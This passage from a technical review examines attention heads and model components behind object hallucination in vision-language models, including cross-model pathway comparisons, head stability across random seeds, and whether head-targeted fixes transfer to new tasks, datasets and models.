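The heads differ by model. Kang and colleagues name them only for the two LLaVA-1.5 models. The top two in the 7B model are L14H24 and L14H13, and the three in the 13B model are L15H39, L16H30 and L7H2. The 7B model has no head 39. Both 7B heads are at a normalised depth of 0.44. Two of the 13B heads are close to that, at 0.38 and 0.40, but L7H2 is at 0.18, well outside the middle layers.

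Kang and colleagues conclude that localization heads are an innate property of these models. Results from the ten models support this claim for models from 2023 or 2024 that have up to 13B parameters and keep the image as a grid of tokens.

### Two pathways in five newer models

Liu and colleagues used activation patching to study a newer and more varied group of five models. For each model, they compared every component's indirect effect on correct and on wrong answers to 1,000 adversarial POPE questions. Only 126 to 159 of each model's answers were wrong.

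To be included in a pathway, a component needed a statistically significant difference between the two groups, after correction for testing many components, and a Cohen's d above 0.3 or below −0.3. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Components with a positive d form the grounding pathway, and those with a negative d form the hallucination pathway.

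| Model | Language model | Layers × heads | Components tested | Grounding | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 36 × 32 | 72 | 14 | 12 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Mistral | 32 × 32 | 64 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Llama 3 | 40 × 32 | 80 | 11 | 20 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 28 × 28 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| InternVL3-14B | Qwen2.5 | 48 × 40 | 96 | 29 | 16 |

Both pathways appear in all five models, even when the cut-off for d moves to 0.25 or 0.35. This is weaker evidence of a shared organisation than it seems, because sorting components by the sign of a difference will produce two groups in any model with both positive and negative differences. The groups also vary in size across models, from 6 hallucination components in InternVL3-8B to 30 in LLaVA-v1.6.

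Each component is a whole attention step or feed-forward step, so these results don't identify individual heads. Of the 15 grounding components that rank in the top three for their model, 13 are feed-forward steps, and the other two are attention steps in Llama-3.2-Vision. Of the 15 top-ranked hallucination components, 7 are attention steps. Yang and colleagues found that removing attention steps from LLaVA-1.5-7B affected hallucinated words much more than removing feed-forward steps, but they studied captions and removed components instead of restoring them. A late feed-forward step can recover a lot of the answer by processing information that earlier heads have brought in, so its large effect doesn't mean that heads are unimportant for reading the image.

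### Why the grounding pathway reverses on wrong answers

This reversal is the most consistent result across the five models. Liu and colleagues measured it on 400 questions per model. The table gives the average indirect effect of each component. A positive number means that restoring the component moved the model towards the correct answer.

| Model | Grounding, correct answers | Grounding, wrong answers | Hallucination, correct answers | Hallucination, wrong answers |
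|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.59 | −1.08 | −0.53 | +0.01 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | +0.51 | −0.31 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.83 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.67 | −0.28 | −0.46 | +0.09 |

Of the grounding effects, 61% to 83% were positive on correct answers, compared with only 21% to 33% on wrong answers. Liu and colleagues infer that the visual evidence is still present when a model hallucinates. In their account, the grounding components still carry a strong signal, but it now follows the language model's predictions about what is in the image.

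The experiment's design could produce the same reversal without that mechanism. Suppose the noise leaves the model undecided, with a difference Δ of 0 between the correct and the incorrect answer. Restoring a component that carries part of the clean run's state then moves Δ up if the model was right in that run (Δ = +2) and down if it was wrong (Δ = −2). The effect of any component that helps carry the model's answer will therefore change sign, whatever led the model to that answer. The reversal would recur in almost any model tested this way, so it is weak evidence on whether five models hallucinate for the same reason.

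The results in the hallucination columns also don't fit the pathway's name. On wrong answers, restoring one of these components moved four of the five models slightly towards the correct answer, though the effect in Qwen3-VL is almost zero. On correct answers, it moved all five away from the correct answer. These components seem to work against whatever answer the model gives, while the grounding components support it. However, scaling the hallucination components down reduced wrong answers on POPE in every model, so a different kind of test gives the name some support.

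### Do the models agree in depth?

Liu and colleagues convert layers to normalised depth and compare the models at two levels. At the coarse level, they report that hallucination components gather in the early layers and at both ends of the network, and grounding components in the middle to late layers. They tested this with Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two proportions differ by more than chance, on the six pairs of four models, leaving out InternVL3-14B. No pair differed significantly. At the fine level, they correlated the models' effect sizes along the depth of the network.

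| Pair | Fisher's test, p | Correlation along depth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.72 | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.71 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B | 0.62 | +0.24 | 0.04 to 0.42 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 and Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.23 | +0.06 | −0.15 to 0.28 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL3-8B | 1.00 | −0.21 | −0.39 to −0.02 |
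| InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.35 | −0.33 | −0.47 to −0.18 |

They summarise this as shared organisation with distinct wiring. The claim of shared organisation rests on the absence of a significant difference, which is weak support when the groups are this small. Suppose, with invented proportions, that 8 of Qwen3-VL's 12 hallucination components were in early layers but only 2 of InternVL3-8B's 6. Fisher's test would give p = 0.32, even though the proportion in early layers would be two thirds in one model and one third in the other. The test would usually miss a real difference of that size.

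An ordinary significance test can't support the absence of a correlation, so Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction. Two of the six pairs passed, both involving LLaVA-v1.6. Liu and colleagues describe the other four as inconclusive rather than significantly correlated.

However, the reported intervals for all four of those pairs exclude zero, and three of the correlations are negative. A negative correlation means that at depths where one model's components favour correct answers, the other's tend to favour wrong ones. If both models had their grounding components late and their hallucination components early, the correlation should be positive. The reported intervals may be too narrow, because neighbouring layers probably behave alike, and a weak correlation of either sign could then be noise.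 Even so, the results are stronger evidence against a shared depth pattern than for one.

Llama-3.2-Vision is the clearest exception, because it reverses the general order, at least among its strongest components. Its three strongest grounding components are at normalised depths of 0.08, 0.31 and 0.03, and its three strongest hallucination components are at 0.41, 0.18 and 0.49.

Liu and colleagues think the two pathways develop while a model learns from images, and don't come from a particular language model or design. But they did not patch any model before its visual training, and a text-only model may already have some components that support its answers and others that oppose them. Testing several checkpoints from one training run would show when the pathways appear.

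### From 8B to 14B

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B are the best pair in this study for isolating the effect of model size. They connect the vision encoder to the language model in the same way, and both use Qwen2.5 language models, though the two were trained separately. They also hallucinate at similar rates, 12.6% and 13.4%.

Liu and colleagues report that effect sizes agree no better between these two models than between models from different families, but they give no correlation for the pair. The three strongest grounding components of the 8B model are at depths of 0.70 to 0.81. Two of the 14B model's are at 0.68 and 0.74, but the third is in the first layer. The strongest hallucination components hardly correspond. Two of the 8B model's three are in the first and last layers, while the 14B model's are at 0.04, 0.09 and 0.32.

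The 14B model seems to have a larger hallucination pathway, with 16 of 96 components (17%) against 6 of 56 (11%) in the smaller model, but with a cut-off of d = 0.35 the share is 9% in both. The five grounding components in the later part of the network, all feed-forward steps, are therefore the best candidates for carrying over between model sizes.

Wang and colleagues made a second comparison of model sizes with their Role-Break detector. It separated hallucinated from correct words slightly better in LLaVA-1.5-13B than in LLaVA-1.5-7B on all four benchmarks, with gains of 0.2 to 1.0 points of AUROC. They conclude that the attention signals of individual heads become clearer in larger models. Such small gains in one pair of models are weak evidence for that, and the detector also gets more inputs from the 13B model (4,800, against 3,072 from the 7B). They trained a new detector for each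 model, so the result shows that the method transfers, but the weights it gives to particular heads don't.

### Designs that change what a head can read

Both size comparisons use models that put image tokens in the same sequence as the text tokens, whereas Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image outside that sequence. Of its 40 layers, 8 are cross-attention layers, where the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. In the other 32 layers, text tokens attend only to one another.

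The image-attention share is not informative in a model that processes images through separate cross-attention layers. In those layers the softmax covers only the image, so every head has a share of 1, while every head in the other layers has a share of 0. The threshold that Kang and colleagues use would therefore select only the 256 heads in the 8 cross-attention layers, and it would select all of them. Spatial entropy could still rank those heads, but their depth would reflect where the designers placed the layers, so it would not be evidence of where a model learns to read images.

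Patching whole components avoids this problem, and it gave a sensible result in Llama-3.2-Vision, where the strongest grounding component that Liu and colleagues found is the attention step of layer 3, a cross-attention layer. Their other check on the pathways, which used the logit lens to test whether grounding layers raise the score of the correct answer, worked less well. The two pathways differed in the expected direction in four models. In Llama-3.2-Vision, however, the grounding layers lowered the correct answer's score on average even when the model got the question right, and the two pathways did not differ significantly on wrong answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's alternation between two kinds of layer, which breaks the steady build-up of an answer that the logit lens relies on.

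Wang and colleagues report that only 8 of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers use full attention, with 16 heads each, so they could measure attention shares at only 128 head positions, compared with 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their detector still reached an AUROC of 97.7% on POPE and 96.0% on COCO captions, though a rival detector that reads the heads' output vectors did slightly better on captions, at 97.4%.

These 128 positions are enough to detect a hallucination, but they may not include the heads that cause it or those that read the image. The other 24 layers, which this measurement doesn't cover, can also move image information into the text tokens before a full-attention layer processes them. A head with a low image-attention share could then still pass on a lot of information about the image.

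Lists of heads also overlap more by chance when a model has fewer heads. Two random lists of 20 heads out of 128 share 3.1 heads on average, eight times as many as in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A fix that switches off 20 heads would disable 16% of all heads instead of 2%. For both reasons, a cut-off such as "the top 20" can't be carried over unchanged from one design to the other.

### The same architecture from a different random start

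InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision differ in size, training data and design all at once. The cleanest test of whether a kind of head recurs is to train one architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Researchers have done this with small text-only models.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways parts of two models can correspond. They can do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of weights. Trott regards doing the same job as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

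Trott tested when and at what depth heads that attend to the immediately preceding token form. He used four sizes of Pythia, an open family of text-only models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size. In every run, such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. Their depth was much less regular. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. In larger models, the heads developed slightly earlier and reached a higher peak, which suggests that size can strengthen a kind of head without changing what it does. Trott identified the heads by their attention alone and did not test their effect on the output.

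Previous-token heads are about the simplest heads there are. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* covers all the heads of 26 small architectures. The researchers trained each architecture with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times, and GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 5 times. For head i in one run, they calculated

stability(i) = average over the other runs of [ highest similarity between head i and any head in the same layer ]

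Similarity is the cosine similarity of two attention maps, averaged over 100 prompts. Each head is compared with its best match in the layer because the order of the heads is arbitrary. A stability of 0.70 can mean that a head has a fairly similar counterpart in every run, or a near-perfect one in some runs and none in others.

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, stability averaged 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the models with 8 and 12 layers, the least stable layer was at a normalised depth of 0.4 to 0.8. That range includes the top localization heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the heads that contributed most to naming the main object. The gap between the most and least stable layers was also wider in deeper models, so instability may be worse in a network of 32 layers or more than in these small models.

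Part of the dip may come from how stability is measured. The same study found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while heads in the middle layers differ most from their neighbours. When all the heads in a layer look alike, any of them makes a good match, so measured stability is high even if no particular head has reappeared. A wrong match lowers the score much more for a distinctive head. Comparing the similarity of each best match with that of random pairs from the same layer would separate this effect from a real drop in stability.

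Several other results bear on vision-language models:

- Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. A prompt for LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens before the text even starts, although nobody can say from this range whether the fall continues.
- Training with AdamW, an optimiser that also shrinks the weights a little at each step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models, with almost no change in performance. Two developers with the same design but different training settings could therefore get different degrees of agreement.
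- Heads were less stable than the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Separate runs may reach similar internal states by dividing the work differently among their heads. The researchers used different similarity measures for the two, so the size of the gap is uncertain.
- When the researchers mapped heads from all the architectures by their activations, heads at the same normalised depth clustered together. This is some justification for comparing models of different sizes by normalised depth.

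Larger structures seem to recur more reliably than single heads. The appendix of *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives a two-dimensional map for each of four models trained from different seeds, showing how the model's heads respond to different kinds of token. The overall shape was very similar in all four. The runs differed most late in training, after the heads had begun to specialise.

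All three studies examined text-only models, so they don't cover the heads that learn to read images. Randomness in a vision-language model comes from both the seed of the base language model and the visual training, including the projector's starting weights and the order of the images. Repeating only the visual training on the same base model would take fairly little compute, and researchers could compare heads with the same index across runs.

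Changing the seed of the base model is harder, but the Pythia runs that Trott used are public. A researcher could connect the same vision encoder to all nine seeds of the 410-million-parameter model, train each on the same pictures, and match the heads by behaviour. Finding the same localization heads in all nine would be strong evidence that they are a general product of this kind of training. Not finding them would be harder to interpret, because the model might just be too small. The top heads of DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, which is three times as large, were much less accurate than those of the 7B models.

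## Does a fix aimed at chosen heads work on other tasks, datasets and models?

Changing similar heads at similar depths can affect two models differently, so the most practical test of stability is to change the heads and compare the models' answers before and after.

Researchers use "transfer" for two different experiments. In one, they apply an existing list of heads to new photographs, a new task or another model, which tests the heads themselves. In the other, they repeat the search on another model and get a new list. This tests only the search method, which can succeed even when the two lists share no heads.

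### From COCO photographs to Nocaps

Yang and colleagues reuse their hallucination heads on new photographs with a method called adaptive deactivation (AD-HH). Before each new word, it adds up the attention that each of these heads gives to the user's text and the words already written. If a head's sum is above a threshold τ, it sets that head's text weights to zero for that word.

Suppose τ is 0.4 and a head puts 0.55 of its attention on text, 0.15 on the image and 0.30 on the system prompt. The method removes the attention on text, so the head can pass on information only from the image and the system prompt. If the head puts 0.35 on text at the next word, the method doesn't change its attention.

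Yang and colleagues found the heads on COCO training photographs. They tested the fix on 500 COCO validation photographs and on 500 from the part of Nocaps, a captioning dataset, with objects that don't appear in COCO. They also tried fine-tuning the hallucination heads for a few hundred steps with a penalty on their attention to text. Each cell gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRs), then the percentage of mentioned objects that were hallucinated (CHAIRi).

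| Model and photographs | Unmodified | Adaptive deactivation | Fine-tuned heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 51.8 / 13.3 | 29.6 / 8.0 | 35.0 / 8.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Nocaps | 43.2 / 14.3 | 35.6 / 9.4 | 35.4 / 11.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, COCO | 40.6 / 13.7 | 35.2 / 11.7 | 32.0 / 11.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, Nocaps | 57.4 / 20.0 | 46.8 / 16.2 | 45.2 / 16.8 |

The fix still works on Nocaps, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B the gain is much smaller than on COCO by one measure. Adaptive deactivation lowered CHAIRs by 43% on COCO and 18% on Nocaps. CHAIRi, the word-level measure, fell by similar amounts, 40% and 34%. The two measures can disagree because CHAIRs still counts a caption with three wrong objects as a failure after the fix removes two of them. In MiniGPT-4, the gain was slightly larger on Nocaps than on COCO.

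The Nocaps figures are probably the fairer test. Yang and colleagues tried different strengths of the fix on COCO validation photographs, and the COCO test drew on the same collection, so its result may make the fix look slightly better than it is.

The settings did not carry over between the models. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses 20 heads and τ = 0.4, while MiniGPT-4 uses 10 of its own heads and τ = 0.5. Even with these settings, adaptive deactivation helped MiniGPT-4 no more than OPERA, a decoding method that doesn't select heads and reached a CHAIRs of 35.2% on COCO and 46.2% on Nocaps. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, OPERA barely helped on COCO (50.2%), so the evidence that choosing heads helps is much stronger for that model.

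The random-head control also comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Fine-tuning 30 random heads raised CHAIRs (lower is better) from 51.8% to 54.4%, and fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 56.3%. Fine-tuning the top 30 hallucination heads lowered it to 35.0%. The random heads were not matched by layer, so this control can't show whether the improvement came from choosing those particular heads or from choosing their layers.

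The effect of adaptive deactivation on BLEU, which measures how closely captions match human ones, also varied by dataset. BLEU stayed almost the same on COCO (17.9 before, 17.8 after) but fell from 24.6 to 23.1 on Nocaps. Fine-tuning raised it on both.

On broader tests, adaptive deactivation raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions, from 31.4 to 34.3. Its total score on MME, a set of yes/no questions, rose by only about 1%. A small change is not surprising, since MME covers much more than hallucination. But the result is not evidence that heads chosen for their effect on captions are equally useful for yes/no answers, and the rankings of Qian and colleagues suggest that they are not.

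### Running the same search on larger models

Yang and colleagues also applied their method to four larger models. They reran the search with new contrastive scores for each model, and the gains were smaller than in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Model | CHAIRs before → after | CHAIRi before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 → 29.6 | 13.3 → 8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 28.4 → 22.6 | 7.4 → 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 → 38.8 | 12.4 → 9.4 |
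| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 → 34.8 | 12.6 → 12.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 → 20.4 | 6.4 → 5.6 |

Chameleon's CHAIRi barely changed. Its developers trained it on images and text together from the start, so it has no text-only base model to inherit hallucination heads from. That might explain the weak result, but one model isn't enough to show that it does. For LLaVA-1.6-34B, a drop of 2.8 points is 14 captions if the test again used 500, a difference that chance could produce.

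Larger LLaVA models also have fewer salient heads, meaning those with at least a quarter of the highest contrastive score. The 7B model has 42, the 13B has 37 and the 34B has 10. These counts are rough, because one very strong head can raise the cut-off and shrink the count. Yang and colleagues report using the same settings as before. If that means 20 heads, half of the heads they changed in the 34B model would have scored below the cut-off.

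The threshold means something different in Llama-3.2-Vision, because a high text share in its 32 text-only layers doesn't mean that a head is neglecting the image. The fix still lowered CHAIRi by a third, but not necessarily for the same reason as in LLaVA.

### From a wrong number to a wrong colour

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* provides a stricter test because it applies an unchanged list of prompt-copying heads to a new task. It found the heads with prompts that overstated the number of objects in a picture, then removed them while the model answered prompts that named the wrong colour, such as a request to describe a purple banana when the banana was yellow.

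As a control in the counting test, the researchers removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. They removed ten heads from LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three from Qwen2-VL. The figures are percentages of responses.

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies the wrong number** | | | |
| Unmodified | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| Random heads removed | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
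| Prompt-copying heads removed | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| **Gives the true number** | | | |
| Unmodified | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| Random heads removed | 48.5 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
| Prompt-copying heads removed | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| **Copies the wrong colour** | | | |
| Unmodified | 99.0 | 79.7 | 85.2 |
| Prompt-copying heads removed | 4.8 | 20.3 | 44.6 |

Removing the chosen heads lowered copying of the number by 41 to 54 points, compared with 2 to 6 points for random heads. Which heads are removed clearly matters in all three models, but the photographs used to choose them came from the same benchmark as the counting test.

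The colour test doesn't have that problem, because it uses different images and the researchers didn't use it to choose the heads. Colour copying fell by 94 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision (95% of its starting rate), 59 in Qwen2-VL (75%) and 41 in Janus-Pro (48%). The researchers give no figures for removing random heads in the colour test, but the counting results make it unlikely that this would have nearly as large an effect.

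After the heads were removed, models that avoided the prompted answer did not always give the correct one. In the colour test, 10% to 16% of responses after removal named no colour. The models named the correct colour in 79% of responses for LLaVA-OneVision, 70% for Qwen2-VL and 45% for Janus-Pro. In the counting test, the share of responses that matched neither the prompted nor the true number rose from 12% to 21% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 6% to 26% in Qwen2-VL and from 5% to 19% in Janus-Pro.

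The colour task also closely resembles the counting task. Both prompts have the form "Describe the ...", and both contain one false word for the model to repeat. The result is good evidence that these heads copy from the prompt in general, not just numbers, but it is no evidence that removing them would prevent other hallucinations. On POPE, accuracy after removal stayed at 89.3% in LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point in each of the other two models. The researchers present this as a sign that the fix has no side effects, and it is, but it also means the fix does almost nothing to reduce invented objects.

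The models kept their other abilities fairly well. When asked to repeat a true sentence, LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro did so as often as before, while Qwen2-VL's rate fell from 100% to 96%. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-OneVision gained 0.2 points, Qwen2-VL lost 1.1 and Janus-Pro lost 1.7.

Two other studies also moved a fixed list of heads between tasks. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified 32 "gaze heads" on a task about letters and reused them on pictures of coloured shapes, with a different prompt and kind of answer. Copying the outputs of these heads from a run on one picture into a run on another changed the answer to the shape in the first picture in 82% of cases, while copying 32 random heads never changed the shape. When the researchers searched for heads on the shape task, the top 32 changed the answer in every case. The list from the letter task therefore kept most of its effect,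 and a new search would add roughly 18 percentage points.

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) examines how Qwen2.5-VL responds when a picture and a caption disagree. The researchers found three heads using photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, multiplied each head's output by ten, and tested the effect on other datasets. L19H26 always made the model better at reporting what the picture showed, and L13H26 did the same for the caption. L11H14, which they call a router head because it serves both sources, helped on most datasets but failed on CUB-Color. The router head may have been less reliable because choosing the source that the question asks about is arguably harder than pushing the model towards one source.

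### From absent objects to attributes and relations

Liu and colleagues tested whether a fix for one type of hallucination works on others. They multiplied the outputs of each model's hallucination pathway by a factor s below 1. They chose s on 100 adversarial POPE questions, along with the number of components for LLaVA-v1.6, and kept those settings for everything else. The fix acts on whole attention and feed-forward steps, not single heads.

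The table shows how much the rate of hallucinated answers fell, relative to the unmodified model. AMBER's existence questions resemble POPE's.

| Model | Change | POPE, adversarial | AMBER, existence | AMBER, attributes | AMBER, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 components, s = 0.25 | 52% | 10% | negligible | 36% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 10 components, s = 0.5 | 40% | 15% | worse | 6% |
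| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20 components, s = 0.5 | 76% | 42% | 23% | 47% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6 components, s = 0.5 | 64% | 15% | 17% | 39% |
| InternVL3-14B | 16 components, s = 0.5 | 42% | negligible | 3% | worse |

Where the fix transferred well, it seems to have reduced errors about relations more than errors about attributes. Liu and colleagues conclude that it transfers to relation errors but not to attribute errors, but only Qwen3-VL clearly fits that description. In Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B, the fix reduced both kinds of error, with about twice the relative effect on relations. In LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL3-14B, it did little for either.

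InternVL3-14B is the clearest case of the fix failing to transfer. The fix reduced its errors on all three sets of POPE questions, by 29% to 68%, but made no real difference on AMBER's existence questions, which ask about the same thing with other photographs. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the effects of this model's components differ so strongly between correct and wrong answers. Their figures don't support this very well. Llama-3.2-Vision has almost the same difference in its hallucination pathway (0.99 against 1.04 standard deviations), and Qwen3-VL has a larger one in its grounding pathway, yet the fix transferred better to both.

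The controls suggest that the choice of components matters. Scaling the same number of randomly chosen components increased hallucination by 0.7 to 7.2 points, averaged over five draws, in the three models tested. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in all five models.

But the fix may mostly make the models more reluctant to say yes. In Llama-3.2-Vision, wrong yes answers about absent objects fell from 18.4% to 4.4% on adversarial POPE questions, while accuracy stayed almost the same, at 84.8% before and 84.6% after. Half of these questions are about objects that are present. For accuracy to stay flat, correct yes answers must have fallen by about as much as wrong ones:

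accuracy = (share of present objects recognised + share of absent objects rejected) / 2

Before the fix, the model rejected 81.6% of the absent objects, so it must have recognised 88.0% of the present ones. Afterwards it rejected 95.6% and recognised 73.6%. By the same calculation, recognition of present objects fell by 14 points for InternVL3-8B, 7 for InternVL3-14B, 6 for Qwen3-VL and 2 for LLaVA-v1.6. Simply raising a model's threshold for answering yes would also make it reject more absent objects and recognise fewer present ones.

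This matters for AMBER because Liu and colleagues used only the questions whose correct answer is no. Any shift towards "no" looks like an improvement on these questions, and the models' losses on the others aren't measured. A general shift doesn't explain why Qwen3-VL improved on relations but not on attributes, so the fix may be partly selective. Measuring this would require AMBER's other questions too.

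Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. LLaVA-v1.6's hallucination rate on POPE fell by 40%, but only from 5% to 3%. That is a drop from ten wrong answers to six if 200 of the 400 test questions were about absent objects. Scaling only the model's top three or top five components slightly increased hallucination, and scaling all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points.

Liu and colleagues also tried inference-time intervention, which does act on individual heads. It trains a small classifier on each head's output to separate correct from hallucinated answers, then shifts the output of the K best heads along the classifier's direction with strength α. They searched for the best K and α in each model and found 12 heads with α = +10 for Qwen3-VL and 96 heads with α = −15 for InternVL3-8B, so even the direction of the shift differed. Shifting 96 heads of InternVL3-8B the other way, with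 α = +20, raised hallucination from 20% to 74% on the questions used for choosing the settings. Copying a setting from one model to another could therefore greatly increase hallucination, even if the search method works on both.

### How much do the exact 32 heads matter?

The most carefully controlled test of head selection covers one model and one captioning prompt. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) used 200 COCO photographs to select heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ranked heads by how much each head's attention to the image dropped at hallucinated words, then removed candidates one at a time. They kept the 32 heads whose removal most changed the log probability of hallucinated words. These heads were spread over 19 layers.

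They applied two changes to those heads:

- An adapter, which is a small set of extra trainable weights. They trained it to prefer human-written COCO captions to the model's own hallucinated ones.
- A controller that acts while the model writes. It averages the 32 heads' image-attention shares, and if the average g falls below 0.08, it lowers the logit of every word on a list of objects by 10 × (0.08 − g).

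The controller applies a mild penalty. When g is 0.05, the penalty is 0.3, which lowers the odds of an object word relative to any unpenalised word by about a quarter.

On 400 other COCO photographs, the combination lowered CHAIRs from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIRi from 15.6% to 9.6%. CHAIRs was 26.5% with the adapter alone and 31.0% with the controller alone. Average caption length fell from 61 words to 30, and the captions mentioned 70% of the real objects, down from 78%.

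To test whether the choice of heads matters, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter in the same way on 32 random heads, with the same number in each layer and none from the original list. On 200 photographs, 40.0% of captions had a hallucinated object with the random-head adapter, compared with 10.0% with the adapter on the chosen heads. The random-head result was about the same as for the unmodified model. This is strong evidence against any 32 heads in those layers working equally well.

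There are three reasons for caution about this control. It seems to use a single random set, and Kadir and Sonntag's steering test showed how much random sets can differ. The 10.0% is also far below the 26.5% that the adapter scored on the 400 photographs. That gap is too large to be chance with samples of this size, and Sandhu and colleagues don't explain it. They also don't give the caption length for the random-head adapter. Both adapters learned from short human captions, so the chosen heads might differ from the random ones mainly in how easily training them shortens the model's captions.

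The study's results under fixed length limits help to judge how much of the gain comes from shorter captions.

| Limit | Model | Captions with a hallucinated object | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | Unmodified | 28.0% | 49.5 words |
| 64 tokens | Adapter and controller | 21.5% | 27.9 words |
| 128 tokens | Unmodified | 51.3% | 84.2 words |
| 128 tokens | Adapter and controller | 21.5% | 43.7 words |

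The relative reduction grows from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128, which Sandhu and colleagues take as evidence that the gain doesn't come only from cutting captions off. But the modified model wrote about half as many words at both limits, and the reduction is smaller between captions of similar length. The unmodified model at 64 tokens wrote 49.5 words per caption and hallucinated in 28.0% of captions, while the modified model at 128 tokens wrote 43.7 words and hallucinated in 21.5%. This comparison is rough because the 64-token limit cuts off the unmodified model's captions, but it suggests that most of the 58% reduction comes from writing less.

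About 24% of captions contained a hallucinated object whether the fix used only the top 16 heads or all 32. The listed heads worked better than random ones, but the bottom 16 added no visible benefit. A second search that found the same top 16 heads but a different bottom 16 would therefore probably produce an equally good fix.

Sandhu and colleagues also tested SPIN, which reselects heads at each word and which Sarkar and colleagues, who developed it, report greatly reduces hallucination. In the new test, SPIN did slightly worse than the unmodified model at 64 and 80 tokens. At 128 tokens, it lowered CHAIRs from 51.3% to 47.5% but left CHAIRi unchanged. Sandhu and colleagues claim this result only for their own set-up, but it shows that a published gain can disappear when another group changes the details of the test.

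SPIN and the controller both assume that weak attention to the image is a sign of hallucination. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) compared real and hallucinated object words in layers 20 to 27, where object words attended most to the image, and found no systematic difference in the amount of attention. Jiang and colleagues did find a difference in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A fix that acts when image attention is low could therefore work with heads from some layers and do little with heads from others.

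### Moving a list of heads to another model

The natural way to test whether a list of heads carries over to another model is to use two models with the same base language model. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) did this with Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, both based on Llama 3. It identified the top 20 visual retrieval heads in each model, which locate and extract information from the picture. It then masked the heads on each model's list in the other model and measured how often the masked model still found the right object on RefCOCO.

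| Accuracy on RefCOCO (%) | Magma-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.8 | 85.8 |
| Heads found in the other model masked | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| 20 random heads masked | 64.0 | 77.8 |

Masking the other model's heads destroyed the ability almost completely. This is better evidence that models with the same base share image-reading heads than a correlation between head scores. The researchers report that heads also transfer between models with the same base in the Qwen family. They drew the random heads from outside the detected list, apparently without matching them by layer, so some of the damage could come from removing many heads in a few important layers. An accuracy of zero may also mean that the model stopped giving usable answers, as seemed to happen when Bi and colleagues removed many early heads.

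The experiment shows that the borrowed heads are necessary for locating objects, but a hallucination fix has to improve answers, which is harder than making them worse. Two models may need the same heads but tolerate different changes to them, as LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL did when the researchers removed ten prompt-copying heads from each.

*CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, tested whether lists of two kinds of heads transfer between datasets and models. The lists of "arbitration heads" had a positive effect on the models' resistance score in every transfer. The lists of "brake heads", which control whether a model declines to answer, did not transfer reliably. On the SLAKE set of medical questions, brake heads found in Hulu-Med had no effect on abstention in InternVL, and those found in InternVL made abstention worse in Hulu-Med. *CRAFT* concludes that brake heads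 are specific to their setting.

If the models have unrelated base language models, their head numbers would correspond only by chance, so the success of the arbitration heads would need an explanation. The change might work on many heads in those layers, in which case random heads from the same layers of the receiving model should do about as well. If the base models are related, the result would agree with the masking experiment on the two Llama 3 models.

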